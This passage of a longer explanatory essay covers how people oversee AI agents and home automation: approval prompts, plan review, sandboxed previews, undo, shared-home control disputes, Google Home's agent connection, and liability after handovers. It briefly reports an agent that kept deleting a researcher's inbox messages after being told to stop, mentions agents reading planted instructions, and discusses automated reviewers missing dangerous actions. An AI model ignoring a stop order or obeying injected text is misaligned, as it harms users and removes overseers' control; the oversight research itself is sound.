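Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested this kind of filtering on 113 people without software backgrounds. They supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Eleven actions were necessary for the tasks they had set, and seven went beyond those tasks, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass.

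One group approved every action. A second group saw only ten actions picked by a language model, which included all seven unrequested ones. The third group set a standing rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data.

| | Approve every action | Automated review picks out actions | Standing rules |
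| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unrequested actions stopped | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Prompts per person | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Average time spent | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds, including writing the rules |
| Unrequested actions approved when prompted | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |

People who wrote rules stopped the fewest unrequested actions because they mostly left the decision until a prompt appeared. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, then approved two thirds of the unrequested actions they were asked about. Why they approved so many is unclear. People who would have objected to an action may have chosen "never" and so not seen the prompt, but this would not explain why the group stopped fewer actions overall. The group felt about as much in control as the other groups.

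A rule protects someone only if it decides whether an action goes ahead. Nobody had requested either of the actions that read private data, so "never" would have stopped both without blocking anything necessary, yet only ten of the 35 people who wrote rules chose it. For other kinds of action, "never" sometimes blocked something necessary. Yan suggests that the software could detect repeated approvals and propose a narrower rule, such as allowing messages to one person.

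Rules can also be too broad. A programmer who allows an agent to run any Python program has in effect allowed it to do almost anything, so auto mode ignores such rules. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026), a survey of 21 papers and systems, found that commercial agents tend to offer automated review as the only alternative to constant requests for permission, and that users cannot always control that review.

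### Approving a plan

Claude Code users approve 97% of prompts for single actions but reject 39% of plans. Most single commands are probably safe, whereas a plan comes before the work starts and gives the user something substantial to disagree with. But a user may reject a plan because they prefer another approach, so the 39% rejection rate is evidence that people think about plans but doesn't show whether they find the mistakes in them.

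*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested whether people find those mistakes. In the study, 248 people used a simulated assistant for six everyday tasks. Some could edit its plan, some could approve or correct each step, some could do both, and the rest could do neither. These are the success rates for three of the tasks.

| Task | Fully automatic | Person checks steps | Person edits plan | Both |
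| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Exchange currency, with a faulty plan | 0% | 0% | 10% | 13% |
| Set alarms, with a correct plan | 95% | 89% | 75% | 82% |
| Plan a trip, with a correct plan | 6% | 23% | 3% | 22% |

The currency plan put two transactions into one step, but the assistant could perform only one action per step, so it skipped the second. Some people fixed this by splitting the step. The alarm plan was good, and people who edited it often made it worse. The trip plan was correct, but the assistant tended to choose an itinerary that did not match the request, and people could catch this error only by checking the steps.

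Taking part in planning did not make people's trust more accurate. When the plan for booking a TV repair was flawed, at least 90% of the people who could not edit it still trusted it. Taking part also raised mental workload and lowered confidence. The assistant ran on GPT-3.5, an old model, and a current one would write fewer faulty plans. Users would then have fewer mistakes to fix, and their edits would more often risk making a good plan worse. A plan screen would probably work better if users answered questions about what they know best, such as dates and budget, instead of rewriting the steps.

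### Previews and explanations

Sometimes even a careful person cannot judge an action from its approval prompt. Wu and colleagues give the example of a command that clears out temporary files and rebuilds a program. A separate file determines what the command removes, so in one project it deletes only temporary files, while in another it also deletes source code.

The danger may also come from an earlier step. In an example from Hossain and colleagues, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent copies raw invoice data into a file and asks to send the auditor the file. The recipient is right and the file name looks harmless, so a conventional approval prompt gives the user no reason to refuse.

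In one study, volunteers approved 55% of unsafe requests with a conventional prompt and 43.3% when the prompt included the exact details of the action. Adding the user's original instruction and a full log reduced this to 32.5%. With a fourth version, which presented the same facts as the log and stated their combined consequence, volunteers approved 24.2%. The difference between the last two versions could be due to chance.

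Better prompts took longer to read. The median decision took 16 seconds with the conventional prompt and 33 with the consequence summary. At those speeds, 50 prompts would take about 28 minutes instead of 14, and people in a hurry might stop reading the summaries too.

The most reliable way to preview an action is to run it where it can do no lasting harm. Wu and colleagues built a system that saves a copy of the workspace, runs the command with the network disconnected, and reports what changed. A language model then decides whether to keep the result or restore the copy. The system blocked the harmful command in 84.3% of dangerous tasks and a necessary command in 1% of safe tasks. When the model had to predict the effects instead of observing them, it blocked 61.8% of the safe tasks. The reviewer was always a model, so people might not use the reports as well.

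An explanation of the agent's reasoning is less useful than evidence of an action's effects. Hossain and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which explanations could increase over-reliance unless they made the answer easier to check. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested a new interface that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster and felt more confident, but they were not meaningfully more accurate. So an agent that recommends a train should show the list of fares beside its choice, because a user can check a fare much more easily than an argument.

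### Stopping, undoing and checking afterwards

Watching an agent live lets the user step in before it finishes, but takes up much of the time the agent was supposed to save. In research that Hossain and colleagues cite, supervising agents that operate a screen helped people avoid manipulative web pages but also narrowed their attention and added to their mental load.

A stop button can also fail if it only sends the agent a message, because the agent may not obey. Yan recounts how a safety researcher told an agent to confirm before acting, but it began deleting messages from her inbox and continued after she told it to stop. A stop button should use separate software to cut off the agent's access.

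Undo makes many approvals unnecessary, but someone has to notice the mistake. In tests by Wu and colleagues, a system called YoloFS showed the agent what each command had changed and let it reverse the changes. The agent reversed changes in 66 of 102 dangerous tasks, and 33 of the other 36 ended in harm. Undo also cannot recall a password the agent has already sent to someone. For reversible actions, Yan suggests a short countdown during which the user can cancel, with undo available afterwards.

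An activity log has the same weakness, because people may check a lot without checking the right thing. The 36 participants in *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) ran tests and inspected an agent's output, but never produced the one piece of evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. Their confidence was about the same on every task, although their success at finding defects varied a lot. A log is still useful for working out what went wrong, as long as the devices and services write it, because the agent's own account may contain the same mistake as its work.

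### Warnings that appear when trust seems wrong

*Calibrating Trust in Autonomous Systems in a Dynamic Environment* (Okamura and Yamada, 2020) tested a warning that appears only when someone seems to be relying on automation too much or too little. Seventy people flew a simulated drone past 24 points on a road. At each point, they either looked for potholes themselves or left it to the drone. The drone was right 88% of the time in good weather but only 50% in a storm. People checking for themselves were right about 80% of the time in both, so the best approach was to rely on the drone until the storm came and then take over.

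Everyone could see a display of the drone's current reliability. Half of the groups also got the message "This choice might not be a good idea" if their latest choice and at least one of the previous two seemed wrong. Among people who started in good weather, those with the warning inspected 19% of points by hand at first, 50% in the storm and 22% afterwards. Those with only the display showed no significant change, at 23%, 28% and then 26%.

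This counts against relying on a permanent reliability display, such as the running totals that Lee and See's advice would suggest for a home agent, because people may stop looking at it. But people who got the warning still left half the points to a drone that did no better than chance. Among people who started in the storm, those without the warning also adjusted when the storm returned, so the warning may mainly help people adapt sooner. The groups had only 14 to 21 people each, and Okamura and Yamada tested for changes within each group instead of comparing the groups directly.

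Their system could give good advice because the experimenters knew how reliable the drone and the people were. A home agent seldom has this information, but it can detect some causes of failure, such as a temperature sensor that has stopped reporting. It could safely warn the user in those cases without estimating its own ability.

### Should people still approve rare, irreversible actions?

Human approval is most worth keeping for actions that are rare and can't be undone. A household can easily spend a minute reviewing something that happens once a week, and automated reviewers still miss some dangerous actions. Anthropic recommends that users themselves review high-stakes changes to live systems. The students whose agent emailed a professor without showing them the message would have wanted to review it first.

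When prompts are frequent, people may approve serious actions along with routine ones. In the August experiment, 86% of testers let through a rare dangerous command among routine requests. In Yan's study, 35% of the people asked to approve every action let the agent permanently delete an old work timesheet, though they had not requested the deletion. Software also has to recognise which actions are serious enough to need approval. When Yan had a language model sort agents' tools by their likely consequences, a "never" rule based on its labels would not have blocked 14% of the tools it should have.

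Approval prompts are still worth keeping for these actions if the designer removes the routine ones. Removing those would not be enough, because testers approved most of the dangerous commands even early on. The remaining prompts should also look different from everything else, state the consequence, and depend on information the person has and the software lacks. Human review added almost nothing to automated review of clearly dangerous commands, but only a resident may know whether the man at the door is the plumber they called.

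### An interface for one home

Suppose that in one week a family's household agent changes the lighting 200 times, adjusts the heating 50 times, makes five purchases and operates the front-door lock 14 times. If the family had to approve each action, they would get 269 prompts, or about 38 a day, and would soon stop reading them. The interface therefore treats each task differently.

| Task | Before the agent acts | Afterwards | Limit outside the agent's control |
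| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lights | No prompt | Anyone can use the wall switch | The wall switch always works |
| Heating | No prompt within the family's limits | A screen shows the temperature and the next change | A separate thermostat keeps the bedrooms above 17 degrees |
| Purchases | An adult approves one weekly basket | An adult can cancel until the shop packs the order | The payment card has a weekly limit of £80 |
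| Locking the door | No prompt | A message confirms that the bolt has moved | The door always opens from inside without power |
| Unlocking the door | An adult approves each time | The door locks again after two minutes | The lock needs a code that the agent does not have |

Undo is enough for the lights, because a wrong guess only means that someone has to walk to the switch. The family can check a log if they want to know why the hall light keeps coming on.

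Undo works less well for heating, because turning it back on at seven in the morning does not undo a cold night. The family therefore sets limits in advance, and the thermostat enforces them even if the agent fails. If a bedroom sensor stops reporting, the screen shows "No reading from the bedroom since 3 pm. Please check the heating." This warning appears only when something is wrong, so the family is more likely to notice it than a reliability score that is always on display.

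The weekly basket is a plan an adult can check in a minute. New or unusually expensive items come first, for example "New this week: printer ink, £32", and the usual milk and bread are further down. The software takes the items and prices from the shop's own basket rather than from the agent's summary, which could leave something out. An automated reviewer also compares the order with what the family asked for. Anything non-refundable needs separate approval, however cheap.

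The agent has to request approval to unlock the door. The screen shows the camera picture and the words "This will unlock the front door for two minutes", and an adult has to enter the code. There is no "always allow" button, and the door stays locked if nobody answers. Entering a code is slower than tapping "yes", which is inconvenient when a visitor is waiting. The extra step may make people look at the picture first, although none of these experiments tested that.

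A switch in the hall cuts the agent's connection to every device and to the shop. The wall switches, thermostat and door keys keep working, so people can stop the agent and still heat the house.

The family should see three or four prompts a week instead of 269, covering one basket, an occasional unusual purchase and a visitor or two. They can check whether they still read the prompts by repeating the August experiment on a small scale at home. One adult adds 40 tins of cat food to the basket, although the family has no cat, and waits to see whether the other approves it.

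## Whose instructions count in a shared home

In most shared homes, one person chooses how much the agent may do and everyone else lives with the result. In *Who's In Control?*, Geeng and Roesner (2019) studied 18 people in shared smart homes, using interviews and short reports that participants sent during daily life. Whoever installed the devices usually also chose, controlled and fixed them. Participants described negotiations between parents and children but few worries about privacy from the people they lived with. Geeng and Roesner warn that their sample may explain this, since most participants had brought the devices home themselves. People who control the devices may not know how much the others mind.

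*We Just Use What They Give Us* calls the people who add devices to a home "pilot" users and the people who only live with them "passenger" users. Its survey and interviews suggest this split is common. The homes reflected the values of their pilots, so passengers found it harder to fit the devices into their own routines. In the Essex survey and Alan's tariff studies, each person chose a level of autonomy for themselves, but many residents never get that choice.

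People don't always mind when someone else in the home chooses the devices. In *Control in Context* (Zaidi, Karanika and colleagues, 2026), one participant's partner wanted everything to run through Alexa, and the participant did not care which brand they used. But *You, Me, and IoT* (Apthorpe, Emami-Naeini and colleagues, 2022), based on interviews with 13 people and a survey of 508, found that connected devices caused mistrust over surveillance, clashes between preferences and arguments about who could use what.

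Software may not be the best way to settle these arguments. For *Understanding and Improving Security and Privacy in Multi-User Smart Homes*, Zeng and Roesner (2019) built an app that could restrict what people controlled based on their location, or require another resident's supervision. Seven households tried it for a month but made little use of the restrictions, partly because the residents trusted each other. The software must still respond in some way when two residents give a thermostat different instructions.

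### One thermostat dispute under four rules

Suppose Maya owns a flat, installed the thermostat and pays the heating bill. Her schedule keeps the flat at 18 degrees on weekdays, when she is at the office. Her lodger, Tom, works from home and wants 21. One cold Tuesday he turns the heating up. Maya sees the change on her phone and turns the heating back down.

If the owner's instruction comes first, the flat stays at 18 all day. This result is predictable and protects the person who pays, but Maya isn't there to feel the cold. The rule also needs a definition of "owner", because if Tom had bought the thermostat, he could claim that it should follow his instructions.

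If the software follows the latest instruction, Tom can turn the heating up again at 10.10 and Maya can turn it down at 10.15. The temperature then depends on who gives up first, probably Tom, who is trying to work. The software could instead accept changes only from people at home. That would settle this dispute in Tom's favour, but it would also lock out the son who manages his frail mother's heating from twenty minutes away.

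The rule also has to define when a scheduled instruction counts as given. Suppose Maya wrote her schedule in October, and it sets the flat to 18 degrees at noon each day. If the software dates the instruction from October, Tom's change on Tuesday morning is newer and stays in effect. If it dates the instruction from noon, a schedule Maya wrote months ago cancels a change Tom made two hours earlier.

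Dividing control by room or time suits this dispute better. Tom could control the living room from nine to five on weekdays, and Maya at all other times. If each radiator has its own valve, the bedrooms can stay at 18. With a single thermostat in the hall, they can divide control only by time. They would still have to agree about Saturdays, when both are at home.

In a negotiation, the agent looks for a setting that both residents will accept. If Maya wants 18 degrees and Tom wants 21, the average is 19.5, but with averaging, residents can gain by exaggerating. Tom can raise the average to 21 by claiming to want 24, and Maya can bring it back to 18 by claiming to want 12. With three residents, the agent could use the middle request instead. If the third wants 20, the agent sets the flat to 20, even if Tom says 24 and Maya says 12. With only two people there is no middle request, so they have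 to trade. If the extra warmth costs £1.50 a day, Tom could pay that to have his 21 degrees.

Researchers have automated parts of this. *Negotiating Comfort* (2025) simulated families in which a language model played each member, with its own personality and preferred heater setting. The models received the other members' preferences, their current happiness and the weather. They also needed a table of sensible temperatures, because without one a model might suggest 1 degree or 100. This is a good reason to fix the permitted range before any negotiation, although the simulation cannot show whether real families would accept the negotiated result.

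*S5-SHB Agent* (2026) puts safety ahead of negotiation. When two of its software agents send different commands to one device, the system's structure ensures that a command from the safety agent always wins. A language model resolves other conflicts based on the context. If that fails, the system scores the agents on their past performance. In Maya's flat, a safety rule might keep the temperature above 16 whenever anyone is at home, whatever she and Tom agreed.

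*SHACR* (2026) looks for conflicts between rules, explains them to the user and proposes a repair. It may remove a condition or change an action, but not make arbitrary changes. It then checks only whether the two rules still contradict each other. Either changing Tom's rule to 18 or changing Maya's to 21 would pass that check, so somebody still has to decide whose rule should change.

Zaidi and Yang (2023) argue that a home should handle conflicts between routines the way its users expect. But Zaidi and colleagues note that people with different values can expect different results when two routines run at once. Maya and Tom, for example, would each be surprised by the outcome the other considers obvious.

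For this flat, the best arrangement is probably to divide control of the heating by room and time, let whoever is in the room make temporary exceptions, and set a minimum temperature that nobody can override. Giving the owner's instructions priority suits lasting decisions, such as replacing the thermostat.

### Admins and Members in Google Home

Most smart-home platforms used to give each user full control or none, according to *KRATOS* (2019), which proposed a system that settles conflicting settings by users' roles and priorities. PhoneArena reports that until version 3.33 of the Google Home app, everyone invited to a home became an Admin by default, so a weekend guest could delete the whole home. That version added a more limited role called Member, according to CE Pro's *Google Adds Granular Home Access Controls in Latest Google Home App Update* (2025). Google now divides the permissions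 as follows.

| Action | Admin | Member |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Use basic controls, including live camera views | Yes | Yes |
| Change device settings and household automations | Yes | Only with "Settings" permission |
| See the history of cameras, locks and who was home | Yes | Only with "Activity" permission |
| Add or remove devices | Yes | No |
| Add or remove people | Yes | No |
| Delete the home | Yes | No |

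As a Member, Tom could turn up the heating but not rewrite Maya's schedule. If she gave him the Settings permission, he could edit every automation in the flat, including the ones for her bedroom. The permission covers the whole home, so they cannot use it to divide control by room, which would suit them.

The roles also don't settle a dispute between two Admins, since each can change any setting. A couple who are both Admins therefore have something close to the latest-instruction rule, with the added risk that one of them removes the other.

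A child under 13 joins as a Member with both extra permissions off. According to CE Pro, children can still turn on lights, play music or unlock the front door after school. This level of access may suit a sensible twelve-year-old but not a six-year-old.

A nanny or cleaner who joins as a Member without the Activity permission can't look through old recordings, but Admins may be able to view recordings of that worker for up to 60 days. The worker can still watch live video, because Google counts that as a basic control. A family with a camera in a bedroom should know this before inviting anyone. Workers who don't join have even less say. Research that Zaidi and colleagues cite found that bystanders could not control how they interacted with devices in other people's homes.

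Access should also end when the reason for it does. Without an expiry date, somebody has to remember to revoke a cleaner's access after the cleaner leaves. *KRATOS* notes that some smart locks offer guest access that expires, but each maker's version covers only its own products.

When someone voluntarily leaves a Google home, the other residents lose access through it to any thermostats, alarms, locks and cameras that person set up, but they keep access to speakers and Wi-Fi equipment. After a separation, someone could lose app control of the heating in January because a former partner tapped "Leave this home". The remaining residents can avoid this by setting the devices up again under one of their own accounts beforehand.

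### When one resident uses the home against another

*Security and Privacy Perspectives of People Living in Shared Home Environments* (2024) describes conflicts ranging from mild annoyance to partner violence in which the abuser uses smart devices. In 2018 an English court jailed a man for 11 months for stalking his estranged wife. He had listened to her through a wall-mounted tablet that controlled the home's heating, lighting and alarm.

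Rules for ordinary disagreements protect people badly in cases of domestic abuse, because the abuser may administer the system. In a Google home, an Admin can see the history of the locks and cameras, while a partner who is only a Member can't remove the Admin or the cameras from the system. The partner can leave the home in the app, but would then lose access to the devices while the Admin kept it. Zeng and Roesner designed their app for households without abuse and left the problem of abuse open.

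Even a helpful change in settings can be dangerous at the wrong moment. Google notifies people when an Admin removes them from a home, so if a woman removes her abusive partner while they still live together, he will be told. It's safer to plan the change with a domestic-abuse specialist, preserve evidence first, and use a device and account that the abuser has never had access to.

Expert help can at least find the problem. Researchers at Cornell Tech ran a clinic in New York where specialists checked the phones and accounts of 44 survivors and found possible spyware, compromised accounts or risky settings for 23 of them. The clinic looked mainly at phones and accounts rather than whole smart homes, and finding a problem does not by itself stop the abuse. The best-founded advice is therefore modest. Survivors can find out who administers each device, move the accounts when it is safe to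 do so, and keep locks, lights and heating that work without the app. A camera with a physical shutter also helps because a victim can see that it is closed.

### Landlords

A landlord who administers the front-door lock can find out when tenants come and go. In 2019 five tenants in Hell's Kitchen, Manhattan, settled a lawsuit over smart locks in their building. They objected to having to use an app to get home and feared that the landlord could track them. The settlement required the landlord to give them physical keys. Two years later New York City passed the Tenant Data Privacy Act, which requires landlords to get tenants' consent before collecting their data through such entry systems and limits how long landlords may keep it.

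A key lets a tenant open the door without creating a digital record, a protection that a privacy policy cannot offer. A landlord still needs some access, for instance to stop a leak, but an agreed emergency procedure does not require a continuous log of the tenant's comings and goings.

Maya is a landlord too. As an Admin, she might be able to see what time Tom got home on Friday. They could agree that Tom controls every device in his room through his own account, and that she won't look at the front door's history unless something goes wrong.

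### Electricity companies and manufacturers

Some of the people who can change a thermostat do not live in the building. Many electricity companies run demand-response programmes, in which customers agree to use less power when demand is high. According to Parks Associates' *Professional installation in the evolving smart home landscape*, utilities subsidise smart thermostats or give them away, and rely on installers to mount and connect them so that homes can take part.

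On 30 August 2022 the utility Xcel Energy took control of about 22,000 thermostats in Colorado during hot weather, and their owners could not change them for several hours. Some customers reported indoor temperatures as high as 88°F (31°C), according to Denver7, a local television station. The customers had agreed to give up some control when they joined a voluntary programme, which paid them $100 for signing up and $25 a year after that.

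Xcel argued that customers had chosen to take part and that this was an emergency. A power plant had failed unexpectedly while air conditioners were running hard. There is also a good practical argument for the lockout. If each of the 22,000 homes cut its use by one kilowatt, the saving would be 22 megawatts, but if half the customers overrode the change, half the saving would disappear just when the grid needed it.

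But Xcel said it was the first time in the programme's six years that customers could not override their thermostats. Customers may have agreed to the terms and still have come to expect, after six summers, that they could always override the thermostat. The person who signed up may also not have been the one in a hot bedroom. A fair agreement would state the highest temperature the utility may cause, how long an event may last, and whether the override can be disabled. Homes with babies or frail people should keep an override in every event, even if that means a smaller payment.

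Manufacturers can change a home by withdrawing a service. On 25 October 2025, Google ended support for the first two generations of its Nest Learning Thermostat, from 2011 and 2012. Owners could no longer control them from the app or get software updates. Google said the old hardware had become hard to support. The thermostats still ran their schedules, and people could still adjust them with the dial.

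Owners of the Revolv hub, a $300 device that linked lights, locks and other equipment, fared worse than owners of the old thermostats, which would still work offline. Nest bought Revolv in 2014 and shut down the hub's online service in May 2016, which left the hub useless. A buyer can learn more about this risk by disconnecting a device from the internet for an evening than from the maker's promises.

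### Outside agents

Since 16 September 2026, Google has let outside agents connect to its home system through Home MCP. This connection uses the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for linking AI models to data and tools. Constantin (2026), in *Google Home opens to Claude, OpenClaw and other AI agents*, reports that a connected agent can reach every device and its event history. A parent could ask what the children did when they got home and receive the video clips. Early access is for US subscribers on a $20-a-month plan, who must create a Google Cloud project to set it up.

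Google blocks these agents from unlocking doors, so a twelve-year-old Member may unlock the front door but Claude may not. This makes sense, since the child needs to get in and an agent's mistake could let in anyone. Tom's Guide's *Google just made a huge smart home move* also lists opening garage doors and disarming alarms as blocked, but Constantin and Digital Trends mention only doors. A household with a connected garage has reason to check before relying on the wider block.

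Google's *What's new* describes the connection as a way for personal agents to interact with a home safely, but Google's setup guide warns of "unexpected or even undesired behaviour", depending on the agent. Text that an agent reads can also contain a stranger's instructions. The US National Security Agency named this danger as a main concern about such connections in June, according to AI Central's *Agents At The Door*.

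AI Central reports that outside agents currently cannot create automations through Home MCP. This limit is useful because a mistaken automation does harm for much longer than a single mistaken action. If Google lifts the limit, a household should require an adult's approval for each new automation.

An agent needs a user's explicit authorisation to connect, but one resident's permission also exposes information about the others. Maya's agent could work out Tom's habits from the event history even though he never agreed to it. AI Central reports that an agent needs separate authorisation from a household manager to see the names of familiar faces on Nest cameras. This helps protect those names, but it doesn't cover other records, such as when the lights went on.

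Outside agents would also make the latest-instruction rule worse. Maya and Tom will eventually tire of changing the thermostat, but if her agent is told to keep the flat at 18 and his to keep it at 21, the two agents could reverse each other all day. The household therefore needs to give the job to one agent, or have both send requests to a single rule that decides. Home Assistant's *Model Context Protocol*, the documentation for a rival home system, describes a more selective arrangement in which an outside AI app can use only the tools that the user allows, and some sets of tools work only for administrators. With suitable tools, Tom's agent could read the temperature and report it to him but not change it.

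### What to settle before the agent starts

Residents should decide together who may set the agent's level of autonomy for each task. A good starting point is to let people set the level for their own rooms and to require everyone's agreement before the agent gets more autonomy in a shared one. Anyone should be able to lower the level without persuading the others first, because the agent would keep acting while they argued. If someone's health depends on the task, lowering the level must also start a fallback.

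At least two people should be able to administer the system, unless one resident fears another. If only the person who installed it can do so and a pipe bursts while they are abroad, the others will have to find the password before they can use the system to respond. The household should also write down whose account will hold each device when someone moves out, who will remove the old permissions, and who will change the door codes.

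More people should be allowed to override the system than to set its levels. Anyone in a room, including a guest, should be able to change its lights and turn down its heating, within limits that protect people and pipes. People outside the home should need a reason that the residents accepted beforehand. The frail woman's son has one, and so does the electricity company if the residents agreed to its terms, but the company should stay within the limits in those terms. The display should show how long each override lasts.

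Some things in a shared home must always work by hand. In the survey and interviews by Zaidi and colleagues, people moved between apps, voice and physical controls, and fell back on a device's own app or buttons when a central system failed. The survey covered only 43 people, each with at least four smart devices, so it cannot show how common this is. But a central hub can disable many devices when it fails, and voice control depends on knowing what to say. One participant with nearly 50 devices found it hard to remember their names, and a babysitter would be unlikely to know them.

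Google tells users that automations are for convenience only, may not always work, and should not control anything that could injure someone by failing to start or stop. A household that follows this advice will keep manual controls for its lights, heating and front door. It can test them by switching off the router and asking the person who knows least about the system to turn on the hall light, turn up the heating in the living room, and go out the front door and come back in.

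## Who is responsible when control has changed hands

A household may agree on who can change the thermostat without deciding who pays if a software agent floods the kitchen. Responsibility for harm around a handover is hard to assign because the software may make a mistake before a person takes over, and the damage may follow seconds or hours later. The person who had control last is easy to identify and often gets the blame.

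### Blaming the nearest person

Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that human operators are often wrongly blamed for the failures of systems they barely controlled. Elish calls this a moral crumple zone, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. The operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology's reputation.

One of her examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve stuck open and cooling water drained away, but the control room had no direct display of the water level in the reactor. Operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full, so they concluded that there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. The plant's managers had known for weeks about the clogging that set off the accident. Within two weeks, a newspaper blamed human error in a front-page headline.

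In 2009, ice blocked the airspeed sensors on Air France Flight 447, so the autopilot disconnected and the pilots had to take over without the usual protection against stalling. One of them raised the nose when he should have lowered it. The angle became so steep that the computer rejected the reading and the stall warning stopped. Whenever a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the warning started again. The plane crashed, killing all 228 people on board. Airbus already knew that these sensors could ice up and had begun to replace them, but American news reports concentrated on the pilots.

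Elish traces part of the problem to certification. An autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. If the pilot then fails, the certification process leaves nobody else to blame.

Her argument is about public blame, not legal liability, and a few chosen accidents cannot show how common the pattern is. In a counterexample she gives, the press blamed the computer after a radiation therapy machine, the Therac-25, gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. The technicians could not see the fault, and investigators had worked on the case for months before it became public.

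There is a good case for holding the user partly responsible too. Someone who chose a setting, received a clear warning and had time to act contributed to the result. Users would also have less reason to supervise if they were never held responsible, and pedestrians depend on drivers who supervise. But a warning justifies blame only if people can realistically follow it. Many people will fail to watch the road for two hours while the car drives, even if they are clearly told to.

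### Benavides v. Tesla

A Florida jury had to weigh both arguments in 2025. *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, 2025) is the main source for the facts. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S near his home in Key Largo with Autopilot on. Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, steers and controls speed but requires the driver to watch the road. Autopilot limited the car to 45 mph on that road, and McGee pressed the accelerator to reach 62. He then dropped his phone and bent down to find it, and the car ran a stop sign and hit a parked SUV. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injured Dillon Angulo, who were standing beside the SUV.

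Autopilot switched itself off about 1.65 seconds before the impact, with only a visual alert. At 62 mph a car covers about 46 metres in that time, and drivers in experiments needed 2.72 seconds on average to take over. The fact that McGee was in sole control at the moment of the crash is therefore almost useless for judging fault.

The earlier events are more useful, and many of them count against McGee. He admitted that he knew the car was not self-driving and that stopping at signs was his job. If he had been looking, he would have had a clear view of the junction for at least 1,000 feet, about 11 seconds at his speed. About a minute before the crash, the car displayed a warning that it would not brake while he overrode its speed control.

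Other evidence counts against Tesla. The car detected the stop sign, the SUV and a pedestrian, yet it neither braked nor sounded an alarm. The owner's manual restricted automatic steering to highways and limited-access roads, but Tesla let drivers use it on this road.

In three months of ownership, McGee had also collected 23 "strikeouts", which the system imposed for inattention. He often responded by pulling over, shifting into park and back into drive, and switching Autopilot on again. The strikeouts count against both McGee and the carmaker. He knew that he kept failing to pay attention, but the car had recorded it too, so the carmaker had weak grounds for relying on him to supervise.

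Before the trial, Judge Beth Bloom ruled that McGee's admitted carelessness did not automatically make him solely responsible. She gave weight to his testimony that he expected Autopilot to avoid the collision (Stempel, 2025). In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33% responsible and McGee, who was not a defendant, 67%. It set compensation at $129 million, with Tesla's share about $43 million, and added $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla's $243 million total is therefore mostly punitive damages and a poor measure of how the jury divided the fault. Tesla had earlier refused to settle for $60 million (Fortune, 2025).

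Tesla (2025) asked the judge to overturn the verdict, arguing that McGee alone caused the crash, that no car in 2019 would have stopped with the driver's foot on the accelerator, and that such verdicts would make manufacturers abandon safety features. The point about 2019 technology is a fair answer to the claim that the car should have braked by itself, but a weaker one to the claim that Tesla should have blocked Autopilot on unsuitable roads. The car could evidently detect that it was not on a highway, because it applied the 45 mph limit for other roads.

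Causation was the weaker part of the victims' case. Their experts conceded that blocking Autopilot would not have stopped McGee from accelerating, and that he might have reached for his phone anyway. But the jury only had to find that defects were a substantial factor in the crash, not the whole cause.

In February 2026 Bloom upheld the verdict, finding that the evidence "more than supports" it (The Daily Record, *Judge upholds $243M verdict against Tesla over fatal Autopilot crash*, 2026). Tesla appealed, and on 9 November it was still urging the appeals court to throw the verdict out (Curley, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*, 2026). A manufacturers' association has backed Tesla, arguing that the verdict punishes carmakers for drivers' recklessness (Kang, *Biz Group Urges 11th Circ. To Toss $243M Tesla Crash Verdict*, 2026). An association of plaintiffs' lawyers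 replies that liability encourages companies to make safer products (Curley, *Plaintiffs Bar Says $243M Tesla Verdict Doesn't Hurt Innovation*, 2026).

Even if the verdict survives, another jury could divide the fault differently. Benavides was also the first Autopilot case in which the victim was a third party, according to Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*. Warnings to McGee may reduce what Tesla owes him, but they are a much weaker reason to reduce what it owes the two victims, who never bought the car or saw a warning.

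### The UK's Automated Vehicles Act

The UK has tried to settle part of the question in advance. The *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* sets up a system for authorising self-driving cars, and *Part 2 Criminal liability for vehicle use* protects the "user-in-charge", a person in an authorised car who could take control but is not controlling it while the self-driving feature is on. The protection depends on when an offence happens.

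| When the offence happens | Is the user liable for how the car was driven? |
| --- | --- |
| While the car drives itself | No |
| After the car demands a takeover, but before the time allowed runs out | No |
| After the time runs out, if the user has not taken over | Yes, unless the car breached certain conditions of its authorisation |
| After the user takes over, because of something the car did earlier | No, if the user then drives as well as could reasonably be expected of a careful driver |

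The last row covers the problem Elish describes. Suppose the car drifts towards a cyclist and the user grabs the wheel half a second before the collision. The user is in control at the moment of impact but is not responsible for the drift.

The immunity does not cover the user's condition or qualifications, so a drunk or unlicensed user can still commit an offence. It also does not protect anyone who tampers with the equipment so that the feature works where it is not authorised.

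This Act would not have protected McGee, because a driver-assistance system that needs constant supervision is not an authorised self-driving feature. Drivers therefore need to know which kind of car they have. The Department for Transport's *Protecting marketing terms for automated vehicles* (2026) announced regulations that reserve words such as "self-driving" and "driverless" for authorised vehicles. "Autopilot" is not on the list, but a separate offence covers any marketing likely to make people think an unauthorised car can drive itself.

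This immunity covers prosecution but not claims for compensation. Under the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, the insurer compensates people injured by a car that was driving itself, and can then recover the money from whoever was at fault. Victims therefore do not have to wait while the driver and manufacturer dispute liability.

Most of the 2024 scheme's protections do not yet apply. Many of its provisions were not in force in January 2026, according to Mondaq's *Robotaxis, ADAS And The Regulatory Framework For Self-driving Vehicles In Great Britain*. In October, techUK's *Automated Vehicle Safety standards proposed by the government* said the next consultation on the framework was due around the turn of the year. The industry expects wider use of approved cars from 2027.

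Under Part 2, someone who claims the immunity must also prove that they were the user-in-charge at the time and, in most cases, that the period for taking over had not ended. The evidence will usually be in the car or on the manufacturer's computers.

### A record of who was in control

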